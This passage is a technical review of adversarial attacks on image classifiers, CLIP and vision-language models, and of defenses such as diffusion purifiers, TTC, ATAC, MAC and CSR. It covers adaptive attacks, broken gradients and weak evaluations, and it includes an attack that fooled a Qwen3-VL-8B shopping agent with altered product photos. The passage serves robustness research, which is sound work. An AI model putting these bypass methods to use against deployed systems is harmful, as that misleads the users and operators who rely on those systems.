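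Each pixel has its own weights, unlike in an ordinary blur. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. If a pixel takes 90% of its new value from itself and 10% from a neighbor that is 20 levels brighter, it becomes two levels brighter. A second set of weights reduces the contribution of neighbors with very different colors, which protects the outlines of objects. For CIFAR-10, the chain has four filters, covering 5×5, 7×7, 5×5 and 3×3 pixels.

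Averaging neighbors can't create values outside the range already present, so the attack also adds an adjustable perturbation δ before the filters, which then spread it over nearby pixels. Write F for the whole chain. The attack minimizes:

Z_y(x′) − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ(x′) + c · max( LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0 ), where x′ = F(x + δ)

The first two terms are the margin loss, computed on purified copies of x′. At the start, δ is zero and the filters leave the image unchanged. The attack then purifies a batch of copies, averages the gradients, and updates δ and the filter weights with Adam. It stops when the classifier misclassifies most of the copies and the LPIPS perceptual distance is at most 0.05.

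Much of this attack comes from the unconstrained CW attack, including the margin loss, the tanh variables that keep pixel values valid, and a distance penalty in place of a projection. But the penalty is zero until the LPIPS distance exceeds 0.05, so the attack is in effect bounded by a perceptual limit and doesn't search for the smallest perturbation. An L∞ limit of 8/255 caps the change to every color value at the same amount, whereas an LPIPS limit allows larger changes where the comparison network hardly responds to them.

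The table gives robust accuracy with corrected gradients. The CIFAR-10 rows use 128 purified copies, and the ImageNet rows use eight. AutoAttack's L∞ limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Classifier and purifier | Clean, vote | AutoAttack, any wrong copy counts | AutoAttack, vote | Low-frequency, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure | 92.2% | 17.6% | 47.7% | 3.1% |
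| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, GDMP | 92.2% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure | 77.0% | 12.1% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, DiffPure | 77.3% | 21.1% | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, GDMP | 75.0% | 20.7% | 32.8% | 0.4% |

With a single purified copy on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 35.2% for DiffPure and 8.6% for GDMP. The low-frequency figures are for voting only, which is harder to attack. Each row covers 256 images, so 0.4% is one image. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help, since the low-frequency attack reduced its accuracy to 0.8%.

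This result is decisive against the two purifiers, but it is weaker evidence that low frequency is the reason. The two attacks have different limits, and Kassis and colleagues say that smooth changes allow larger perturbations, so size and smoothness change together, as with SmoothFool. The name "low-frequency" is also only partly accurate, because the filters smooth δ but also average the picture itself, which removes its fine detail. StAdv, an older attack that shifts pixels sideways, also defeated the purifiers under voting, although it visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures. The successful attacks clearly share the lack of an L∞ limit.

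The attack stops at the first wrong majority vote, which also favors the attacker, mainly on ImageNet, where each vote uses eight purified copies. If the classifier mislabels 40% of an image's purified copies, at least five of eight will be wrong in 17% of votes. Over ten more steps, the attack then has an 85% chance of getting a wrong vote and stopping, even if the image doesn't improve. A defender who purified the image again would usually get the right answer. With the 128 copies used on CIFAR-10, the vote would be wrong less than 1% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 figures are more convincing. AutoAttack also stopped at the first success, so the stopping rule does not explain the gap between the two attacks.

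### Purifiers that appear to survive

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, confirm the attack's effect on standard purifiers. On CIFAR-10, it reduced both a DiffPure variant and a purifier that denoises in one step to 0.0% accuracy. Their own purifier, TARO, works differently. It adjusts the input by gradient descent toward a target built from two or three denoised versions of the current picture. With two versions, the target is:

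target = u_coarse + γ (u_fine − u_coarse)

The coarse version is made by adding heavy noise and then denoising, which removes more of the perturbation, and the fine version by adding light noise and then denoising, which keeps more detail. With γ = 1.5, a color value of 100 in the coarse version and 110 in the fine one gives a target of 115. A variant called TARO-2-AA adds a second network, taken from the pair's earlier defense AAOpt, that was trained on examples to model adversarial perturbations.

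Under the low-frequency attack, TARO-2-AA kept 90.1% accuracy and AAOpt kept 85.4%. The test used 64 images, averaged over three trials, so the two methods differ by about three images. Both results are too far above 0.0% to be due to chance. The test provides less clear evidence about TARO itself, because both defenses include the learned perturbation model and the comparison leaves out plain TARO. Both defenses also depend on the kinds of attack used to train that model.

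The main concern is the quality of the gradients. In their main norm-bounded tests, Wesego and Rooshenas approximated the gradient through the purifier with a single step, and the two-version form of plain TARO kept 88.3% accuracy. When AutoAttack differentiated through the whole procedure on 128 images, the same defense kept only 71.1%. TARO-2-AA's accuracy barely changed, from 86.9% in the first test to 87.5% in the second. If the low-frequency test also used the one-step gradient, its 90.1% accuracy could be too high, although TARO-2-AA's stability in the bounded tests is somewhat reassuring. Repeating the low-frequency test with full gradients on a larger sample would be more informative than comparing the defenses further.

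A second group reports good results for ordinary purification. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, altered an ImageNet picture's amplitudes, its phases, its pixels directly, or a combination of these. Averaged over all the attacks, accuracies before and after purification were:

| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, then purified | Clean, then purified |
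|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 7.5% | 65.6% | 70.1% |
| ViT-B-16 | 80.5% | 0.9% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 78.8% |

Purification undid almost all the damage, including on the last two classifiers, where the perturbations lay mainly at middle and low frequencies. But the attacks, as described, were not adaptive, because the attack loss used the undefended classifier and the purifier processed the images afterwards. The attack also penalized L2 distance heavily, which tends to produce fragile adversarial images. So the results show that purification removes small frequency-based perturbations that were not optimized against it. This is compatible with purification collapsing when the attacker optimizes through it.

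*MANI-Pure* (2025) proposes improving the noise instead. It assumes that common attacks leave irregular peaks at high frequencies. Uniform noise handles these poorly because it damages the picture's low-frequency content when strong and leaves the perturbation in place when weak. The method therefore adjusts the noise according to the strength of each frequency. This is sensible for attacks that produce those peaks, but an attacker who knows about the method has an obvious reason to put the perturbation at low frequencies, which the method is designed to preserve most.

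### Purifiers in front of multimodal models

Purifiers for multimodal models have had less thorough testing. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (June 2026) reviewed four diffusion-based defenses, three for text classifiers and one, CoDefend, for multimodal language models. CoDefend trains an image purifier on adversarial images and adds a protective prefix to the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published attack that computed gradients through any of the four defenses.

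Their list leaves out purifiers for CLIP, and one of those had already failed such a test. *CLIPure* (2025) purifies the image's embedding instead of its pixels. It uses gradient descent to move the embedding toward those of clean images, with either a diffusion-based objective or a simpler one based on cosine similarity. The paper reports 91.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with previous bests of 71.7% and 59.6%.

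Wesego and Rooshenas traced this result to a broken gradient. Each purification step replaces the embedding z with:

z′ = z − η ∇L(z)

To attack through this step, an attacker needs the derivative of z′ with respect to z, which is I − η∇²L(z). By default, the PyTorch function that computes ∇L treats its result as a constant, so the attacker gets I instead. For example, if z is a single number, L(z) = z²/2 and η = 1.5, the step gives z′ = z − 1.5z = −0.5z. Raising z then lowers z′, but the faulty derivative is 1, so an attacker who follows it moves z in the wrong direction. Averaging over more random draws doesn't help, because every draw has the same error.

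With the full derivative and no smooth perturbation, AutoAttack at the same limit reduced CLIPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%, from 91.1% for the cosine version and 88.0% for the diffusion version. Wesego and Rooshenas were promoting a rival defense, but the explanation is specific and anyone with the code can check it.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes DiffCAP, a pixel purifier that adjusts the amount of noise for each picture. DiffCAP adds noise in small steps until the picture's embeddings before and after a step are similar enough, then denoises the picture. The similarity threshold comes from pairs of clean and adversarial pictures, at the point where both change by similar amounts from one step to the next.

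Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise restores the original label. Their condition is essentially the one behind randomized smoothing. For a perturbation of L2 length d, the standard deviation σ of the noise, relative to the picture, must satisfy:

σ ≥ 2d / ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability that the clean picture gets its right label under the noise, and p₂ is an upper bound for any other label. Even with p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the theorem requires σ = 0.65, or 65% of the pixel range, to cover a change of 1/255 in every color value of a 224-by-224 picture. Covering a brightening of 10/255 requires σ = 6.5. CLIP's chance of recognizing a picture could not reach 99% under either amount of noise, so the theorem gives little assurance against ordinary perturbations and none against large smooth ones. DiffCAP may still work with less noise than the theorem requires,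 but that has to be tested with attacks.

In the test closest to real use, Lin, Guo and colleagues (*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, November 2026) placed purifiers in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, which acted as a shopping agent picking one of five products on a web page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is clearly visible, but people still recognized the products at least as well as in clean photos. They scored each of 60 pages by the most damaging of eight attacks. Five of the attacks are low-frequency, and the other three still work after compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

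A four-step version of a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to the regions that matter most to the model, kept 85.0% accuracy (95% interval 76.7% to 92.5%). JPEG compression, added noise and coarser colors kept at most 40.0% when they reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. None of the attacks behind the 85.0% figure were designed with the defense in mind, so this is good evidence that diffusion purification stops large, partly smooth perturbations better than simple processing does when the attacker doesn't know about it. Lin and colleagues list resistance to attackers who know the defense as a separate requirement.

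Their JPEG results suggest how much that knowledge can matter. With a version of JPEG at quality 20, accuracy on photographs containing text was 70.6% against attacks designed for qualities of 60 to 95. Adding one attack designed for qualities down to 10 lowered this to 58.5%. Lin and colleagues also point to PureProof, an attack on vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, defended by DiffPure and GDMP.

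Purification can also reduce accuracy on unattacked pictures, a problem that tends not to show up in classifier benchmarks. Many purifiers first shrink the picture to the diffusion model's resolution, often 256 by 256 pixels. Doing this with Divide-and-Conquer lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about text in unattacked photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution and voting over 20 results reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

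## Do CLIP's test-time defenses hold when the attacker knows about them?

Some test-time defenses need only CLIP itself, so they take less compute than diffusion purifiers, which need a second large network. They rely on how the embedding of an attacked picture reacts to noise, rotation or blurring. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) showed that attackers could get around earlier defenses of this kind, built for plain image classifiers, by designing attacks specifically for them.

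### Pushing the picture away from where it is

The test-time counterattack (TTC) of Xing and colleagues starts from an observation they call false stability. When they add a little random noise to a picture, its embedding shifts, and the shift is usually smaller for an adversarial image than for a clean one. They measure it with a drift ratio, where n is uniform random noise:

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

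The proposed explanation is that PGD follows the direction to which the embedding responds most strongly, while random noise has almost no component in any single direction. That is true, but it also applies to noise added to the clean picture, so it doesn't really show why noise should affect clean and attacked pictures differently. The measurements are better evidence for that difference than the theory is.

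TTC uses the ratio to decide which pictures to treat:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the picture and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, assume that the picture is clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and take a few PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from that of the picture received, with no change larger than 4/255.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight. With two steps, the weights are 2%, 12% and 87%, counting the initial noise.
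5. Classify the picture with this average perturbation added.

Step 3 needs no label, but it also doesn't favor the correct class. With a linear encoder, adding δ or −δ would move the embedding equally far, so the random start would determine whether the picture moved back toward its true class or further from it. TTC therefore depends on the encoder's curvature. It works if moving the attacked picture back toward its true class changes the embedding more than moving it further away.

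Raising the threshold improves accuracy on attacked pictures but lowers it on clean ones. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, average accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 rose from 18.1% to 39.2% to 44.5%, while average clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8% to 47.8%. The results differ widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, TTC's clean accuracy is the same as with random noise alone, so the check apparently lets the clean pictures through. On ImageNet, the counterattack lowers clean accuracy from 59.7% to 49.4%.

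TTC also improves the accuracy of adversarially fine-tuned models. It raised FARE's accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. Xing and colleagues attribute TeCoA's small gain to fine-tuning having made the encoder much less sensitive to small changes, which limits the counterattack's effect.

All of these results assume an attacker who has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know about the counterattack. In an appendix, Xing and colleagues write down an attack for someone who does know. It replaces the counterattack with a single step, so that the picture CLIP classifies is approximately:

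x″ = x′ + n + η ∇ₙ ‖φ(x′ + n) − φ(x′)‖

Here x′ is the attacker's picture and η is a step size. The attacker runs PGD on x′ to increase the loss at x″. Xing and colleagues say this attack may break TTC but report no results for it.

### Stronger tests of the same defense

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tested TTC with an adaptive attack that approximated TTC's counterattack and smoothed its yes-or-no check so that gradients could pass through. Across six datasets at an attack budget of 4/255, TTC's average accuracy fell from 16.5% under ordinary PGD to 1.3% under the adaptive attack. TTC could change pixels by only 2/255 in the adaptive test, compared with 4/255 in the ordinary one, which may explain a little of the drop.

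An attacker who doesn't know about TTC can do nearly as well. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, ran PGD on undefended CLIP for 100 steps instead of ten. On the nine datasets they share with Xing and colleagues, TTC's average accuracy at 4/255 was 6.8%, compared with 16.7% in the original evaluation. Kim and Um probably also used a weaker counterattack. Their TTC scored 81.9% on clean OxfordPets pictures, close to the 83.4% that Xing and colleagues measured with two counterattack steps and far from the 64.7% with five, the number they used at 4/255. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, AutoAttack at 4/255 left TTC with at most 0.6% accuracy in any of four groups of datasets.

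The counterattack's own limit also affects TTC's accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. The supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* reports that raising the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 and then 16/255 lowered accuracy from 6.8% to 3.9% and then 1.3% on one version of CLIP. On a larger version, accuracy fell from 4.6% to 0.8%, then rose to 25.8%. A single accuracy figure for TTC is therefore of little use without the settings behind it.

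### ATAC and the direction an attack leaves behind

Su and Balogh's own defense, ATAC, corrects the embedding and leaves the pixels alone. It makes five extra views of the picture: a mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees each way. For an attacked picture, they expect all five embeddings to shift in roughly the same direction, because every transformation partly undoes the attack. For a clean picture, the shifts should point in different directions. ATAC measures the agreement as the average cosine similarity between each shift and the mean shift. If it exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the original embedding along the mean shift, seven times as far as the shift itself. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which is presumably a slip, since it would push the embedding away from the views.)

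The factor of seven makes ATAC very different from averaging the views. Suppose an attack puts the true class ten points behind, and the rotated views recover only two. CLIP still gets every view wrong, so a vote among the views would fail. ATAC adds seven times the recovery, or 14 points, so the true class wins by four.

On 13 datasets, ATAC had 80.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255, compared with 33.1% for the best of the other defenses. But its accuracy on clean pictures was only 60.2%. True robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the picture unchanged, which here would have resulted in lower accuracy than PGD did.

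Raising the attack's limit from 1/255 to 4/255 also improved ATAC's accuracy, from 60.0% to 80.9%, even though the higher limit allows every perturbation that the lower one does. Accuracy also rose under bounded CW on six datasets, from 55.3% at 1/255 to 78.6% at 4/255.

Su and Balogh suspected that an untargeted attack moves the embedding directly away from the true class and so reveals where that class was. To test this, they varied how much the attack relied on the true label. The table gives average accuracy on six datasets.

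| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD, stopped at the first error | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| PGD that only moves the embedding, without labels | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| PGD toward a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

The results fit their explanation. The second row also shows that ordinary PGD greatly overestimates this defense's robustness. ATAC kept 98.7% accuracy on STL-10 under PGD with a limit of 127.5/255, which is enough to turn every picture solid gray. Because ATAC's transformations are fixed, it would give all those gray pictures the same label, so its true accuracy at that limit can't be more than about a tenth on STL-10, which has ten classes.

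Su and Balogh also designed two adaptive attacks. The first tries to keep the shifts from agreeing, so that ATAC leaves the wrong embedding uncorrected. The second makes the shifts agree and steers the correction toward a wrong class. On a partly different set of six datasets, ATAC's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 24.3% under the first attack and to 7.2% under the second.

The ATAC paper calls the remaining 7.2% nontrivial robustness. This figure is an upper bound from an attack with only ten steps, and the percentages are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests about 240 pictures per dataset. ATAC is deterministic, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly except for the smoothed threshold, and a longer attack with several restarts would take little compute.

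### Defenses that compare several views

The simplest defense based on altered views is test-time transformation ensembling, which averages CLIP's predictions over the picture, its mirror image and several crops. In Xing and colleagues' tests, it kept 33.3% accuracy at 1/255 and 7.8% at 4/255, with large differences between runs. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 61.8%, slightly above undefended CLIP's 61.5%.

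R-TPT, a prompt-tuning defense, is more elaborate. For each picture, it makes 64 views, adjusts the text prompt so that CLIP becomes more certain about the views, and gives more weight to views whose embeddings have close neighbors. R-TPT took about 15 minutes to process 1,000 pictures, compared with 18 seconds for ATAC on the same graphics card.

Kim and Um's defense, MAC, combines altered views with TTC's counterattack. It uses two views, the original and a randomly altered copy, and counterattacks both. To set the strength, it alters each view again at random and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to its length. A large movement counts as a sign of attack, whereas TTC treats a small movement under weak noise as the sign. The strength is a smooth function of the movement d:

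w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.7) / 0.01))

MAC applies 12% of the counterattack at d = 0.68 and 88% at d = 0.72, so the switch is smooth only in a narrow range.

Kim and Um ran five attacks on MAC and three other defenses, using ten datasets. MTA is a defense that combines the embeddings of up to 127 views. The last column shows the results of an attack designed for MAC and then used on all four defenses.

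| Defense | PGD, 100 steps | DI²-FGSM | CW | AutoAttack | Adaptive to MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 20.8% | 41.4% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| MTA | 25.8% | 14.5% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 29.8% |
| TTC | 6.8% | 5.1% | 42.3% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| MAC | 45.2% | 21.3% | 47.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |

DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the picture during the attack, did the most damage of the four attacks that ignore the defense. It had been weaker than plain PGD in Cui and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned CLIP, but there the model received the attacked picture unaltered. MAC, MTA and R-TPT all process altered copies, so a perturbation that works only on the original pixel grid loses much of its effect on them. DI²-FGSM optimizes its perturbation on resized copies, and it roughly halves the accuracy of R-TPT and MAC.

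On MAC, it even comes within four points of the adaptive attack, which makes the adaptive attack look weak. The supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* says that attack runs the full defense forward but treats it as the identity when computing gradients. This approximation is sensible for the counterattack but not for the random rotation and shift, if the description is meant literally. A rotation of 5 degrees moves the edge of a 224-pixel picture by about ten pixels, so the attacker would apply each gradient to the wrong place. Rotations and shifts are differentiable, so the attacker doesn't need to approximate their gradients.

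This matters because most of MAC's robustness depends on that step. When Kim and Um removed the random rotation, shift and scaling, MAC's accuracy under PGD fell from 45.2% to 6.0%, while removing the blur, noise or color changes lowered it by at most three points. ATAC also depends on geometric transformations. With random color changes in place of rotations and mirroring, its accuracy under attack was 2.7% instead of 76.6%. An attack with exact gradients through the geometric transformations, averaged over many draws and restarted several times, could well push MAC's accuracy far below 17.5%.

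The last column also can't be used to rank the defenses, because R-TPT's 36.2% comes from an attack that wasn't designed to get past R-TPT. Kim and Um do point out, fairly, that MAC does better than TTC even under an attack aimed at MAC.

### Is the smallest perturbation the hardest to undo?

The unconstrained CW attack may be an easier test than a fixed-limit attack for defenses that add noise to the image or shift it slightly, although it is often considered more demanding because it finds perturbations that a fixed limit would miss. In the linear example, weak noise undid almost half of the attacks with κ = 0 and almost none with κ = 1. Results are similar when the noise is raised to a standard deviation of 0.25, with the true label returning in half of the draws for κ = 0, 16% for κ = 0.5 and about 2% for κ = 1.

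This reasoning is only about a toy model, but Kim and Um's results for TTC agree with it. Their CW attack used a fixed c of 3, κ = 0 and 500 steps. They call it bounded but give no limit, and its settings are those of the unconstrained attack without the search over c. It reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.1%, about as low as PGD did. Yet TTC kept 42.3% under CW and only 6.8% under PGD, so a researcher who tested TTC with CW alone would have thought it a fairly good defense. The comparison isn't clean, since the two attacks also differ in their loss and norm, and Kim and Um don't report how large the CW perturbations were. They also didn't try a larger κ, which would have been the most direct check.

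ATAC shows the opposite pattern. Stopping PGD at the first error produces images near the boundary, much as κ = 0 does, and these were harder for ATAC than fully optimized ones (54.1% against 81.4%). This is probably because ATAC, like most of these defenses, must detect an attack before correcting it. Images far past the boundary are hard to correct by chance but easy to detect. An image just past it would be easy to correct, but may look so much like a clean image that the defense doesn't apply a correction.

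An attacker would therefore do best with an image deep enough to withstand the correction but shallow enough to avoid detection. The best depth need not be the same for every picture or defense, so a fair CW test would run several values of κ and count the defense as failing on a picture if the attack succeeds at any of them. CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by 100, so κ = 1 requires a lead of only 0.01 in similarity, and the test should include values of κ well above 1.

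*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that false stability, where adversarial images drift less than clean ones, holds only for weak noise. As the noise increased, adversarial images came to drift much more than clean ones. The same reversal occurred with Gaussian noise, color changes and geometric transformations, but it largely disappeared in adversarially trained versions of CLIP. TTC looks for unusually small drift because it probes with noise of 4/255, whereas at 48/255 an attack would show up as unusually large drift.

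At that strength, plain random noise already gives some protection. Malik and colleagues averaged accuracy on clean pictures with accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255, across eight datasets, and got 63.0% with the noise. Since clean accuracy can't exceed 100%, accuracy under attack must have been at least 26%. Xing and colleagues had found that noise of only 4/255 gave almost no protection.

The linear example doesn't predict that strong noise would rescue so many PGD images. Uniform noise of up to 48/255 moves a picture by only about 0.11 along any one direction, while a perturbation of 4/255 can have an L2 length of 6.09. In a linear model, noise that small in the relevant direction could rescue only the images closest to the boundary. The number rescued suggests that the wrong answers occupy narrow regions, and that strong noise in almost any direction moves the images out of them. Durability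 therefore depends on more than depth past the boundary, and only a measurement can show whether raising κ makes CLIP's adversarial images more durable under strong noise.

Malik and colleagues use the drift under strong noise to decide when to run an existing defense. If the drift is high, the defense runs, and otherwise CLIP classifies the original picture. This raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 63.0% to 66.6% for plain noise, from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC and from 68.8% to 73.2% for R-TPT. On ImageNet and four variants of it, TTC's average rose from 56.1% to 66.2%. Part of the gain comes from no longer damaging clean pictures, which is useful whatever the attacker does.

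TTC's starting figure of 65.7% is surprising, though. It implies at least 31.4% accuracy under attack, and much more if clean accuracy was close to normal. Kim and Um measured 6.8% for TTC under the same kind of attack, and 4.3% on a larger CLIP model. Different counterattack settings could explain the gap, but until someone reconciles the results, it's hard to say how good a defense TTC was before the switch improved it.

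These attacks target CLIP's own scores or visual features. An attacker who knows about the switch could also look for an image whose drift under strong noise is as low as a clean picture's. Such an image would reach CLIP without any defense.

### Smooth perturbations and the signals they leave intact

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* relies on blurring. Its experiments show that the embedding of a clean picture changes little when a filter removes fine detail, while that of an attacked picture changes a lot. The defense, CSR, treats a picture as attacked if the cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after filtering is below 0.85. It then takes three PGD steps, with a limit of 4/255, to increase:

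cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x_low)) − cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x))

CSR's first term pulls the embedding toward that of the filtered picture, x_low, and the second pushes it away from where the attack left it. TTC uses only a push of the second kind, so unlike CSR, it has no target to move the embedding toward.

Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, CSR averaged 58.1% accuracy on 16 datasets, compared with 51.2% for R-TPT and 24.5% for TTC, and it lost less than a point on clean images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it scored 66.4% on general objects and 60.3% on fine-grained categories. CSR also helped LLaVA, which is rare for a defense of this kind. On images altered by up to 16/255, it raised LLaVA's captioning accuracy from 21.3% to 64.3% and its question-answering accuracy from 22.6% to 65.6%, where 100% is the undefended model's score without an attack. TTC added fewer than five points to either.

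The attacks behind the classification results were almost certainly not adapted to the defense. In the same comparison, TeCoA's accuracy on general objects fell only from 66.3% to 65.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, whereas Cui and colleagues' PGD left a similar TeCoA model with 6.8% at that limit when they attacked it directly. The obvious explanation is that the adversarial images were made on undefended CLIP and then shown to every defended model. CSR's accuracy is also slightly higher under 50-step PGD than on clean images in three of the four groups of datasets, a warning sign ATAC also showed. Like ATAC, CSR does worse against attacks that reveal less about the true class. On ImageNet at 4/255, its accuracy was 60.3% under PGD against the true label but 46.9% when PGD aimed for a chosen wrong class.

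A smooth perturbation should defeat CSR in two ways. The filter doesn't remove it, so the embeddings before and after filtering match and CSR treats the picture as clean. If the defense does run, it steers toward a filtered picture that is just as corrupted as the unfiltered one.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR) reports a test close to this as a limitation. The attack changes the colors of the whole image by applying a curve to each color channel, so pixels with the same value in a channel change by the same amount. Accuracy on ImageNet was 2.2% without a defense, 3.7% with CSR and 6.4% with TTC. With a sharp-edged adversarial patch of 32 by 32 pixels in one corner, accuracy was 57.3% with CSR and 30.0% with TTC. The global color change therefore broke CSR without making use of its design, whereas AutoAttack at 4/255 failed to break it.

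The color attack isn't bound by an L∞ limit, so it doesn't contradict CSR's figures at 4/255. But the paper's objection that low-frequency attacks leave visible waves doesn't apply to it, because changing color curves needn't leave any. The result can look like an ordinary photo filter, which is common in uploaded pictures.

For the other defenses, we can only infer what would happen. If a perturbation darkened the whole picture evenly, ATAC's rotated and mirrored views would all be equally dark, so their embeddings would differ from the original's only because of the rotation or mirroring, as they do for a clean picture. These embedding shifts would probably point in different directions, so ATAC would not correct the wrong answer. At its strongest, MAC's blur has a standard deviation of 1.2 pixels, which leaves 97% of a pattern that repeats every 32 pixels but only 17% of one that repeats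 every four. MAC's rotations and shifts also leave a smooth perturbation almost intact, because they move it along with the picture.

Drift under random noise is harder to predict. The noise contains all frequencies equally, and the drift depends on how sharply the encoder's output changes around the picture, not on what the perturbation looks like. If a smooth change moves CLIP into a broader region of wrong answers than PGD does, the drift would resemble a clean picture's and Malik and colleagues' switch would stay off. If the region is equally narrow, the switch would work as before. TTC's 6.4% under the color attack is discouraging, but it doesn't show whether TTC failed to detect the attack or failed to correct it. Measuring the drift of color-shifted images at noise levels from 4/255 to 48/255 would settle the question with little compute.

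### Is it reasonable to keep the defense secret?

Xing and colleagues have a reasonable argument for assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the defense. CLIP's weights are public, but the counterattack runs on the user's side after the image arrives. Someone who posts an altered image online for many systems to read can't know what each system does to it, so accuracy under a defense-unaware attack is a useful measure in that situation.

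The assumption is much weaker for an attacker who targets one system. The code for TTC and MAC is public, and most users will keep the default settings. The extra computation doesn't deter attackers either. Su and Balogh count it as an advantage of ATAC that adaptive attacks on it take several times as long as those on TTC, but they still take only 0.65 seconds per picture.

The attacker may not need to know which defense is in use either, because the defenses have so much in common. The attack designed for MAC reduced TTC to 2.4%, compared with 6.8% under PGD. The same attack did barely more damage than PGD to R-TPT (36.2% against 37.5%) and less than PGD to MTA. But DI²-FGSM, which is based only on the assumption that the image may be resized, did more damage than PGD to all four defenses.

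Hiding the randomness protects a defense better than hiding the method, because an attacker who has read the code still can't predict the next random draw. But the attacker can average over the draws, as expectation over transformation does, and MAC lost more than half of its accuracy to such an attack even though the gradients were questionable. CSR's filter is a fixed linear operation and its correction takes only three steps, so an attacker could differentiate through both with modest compute, or add a loss term that keeps the similarity above 0.85.
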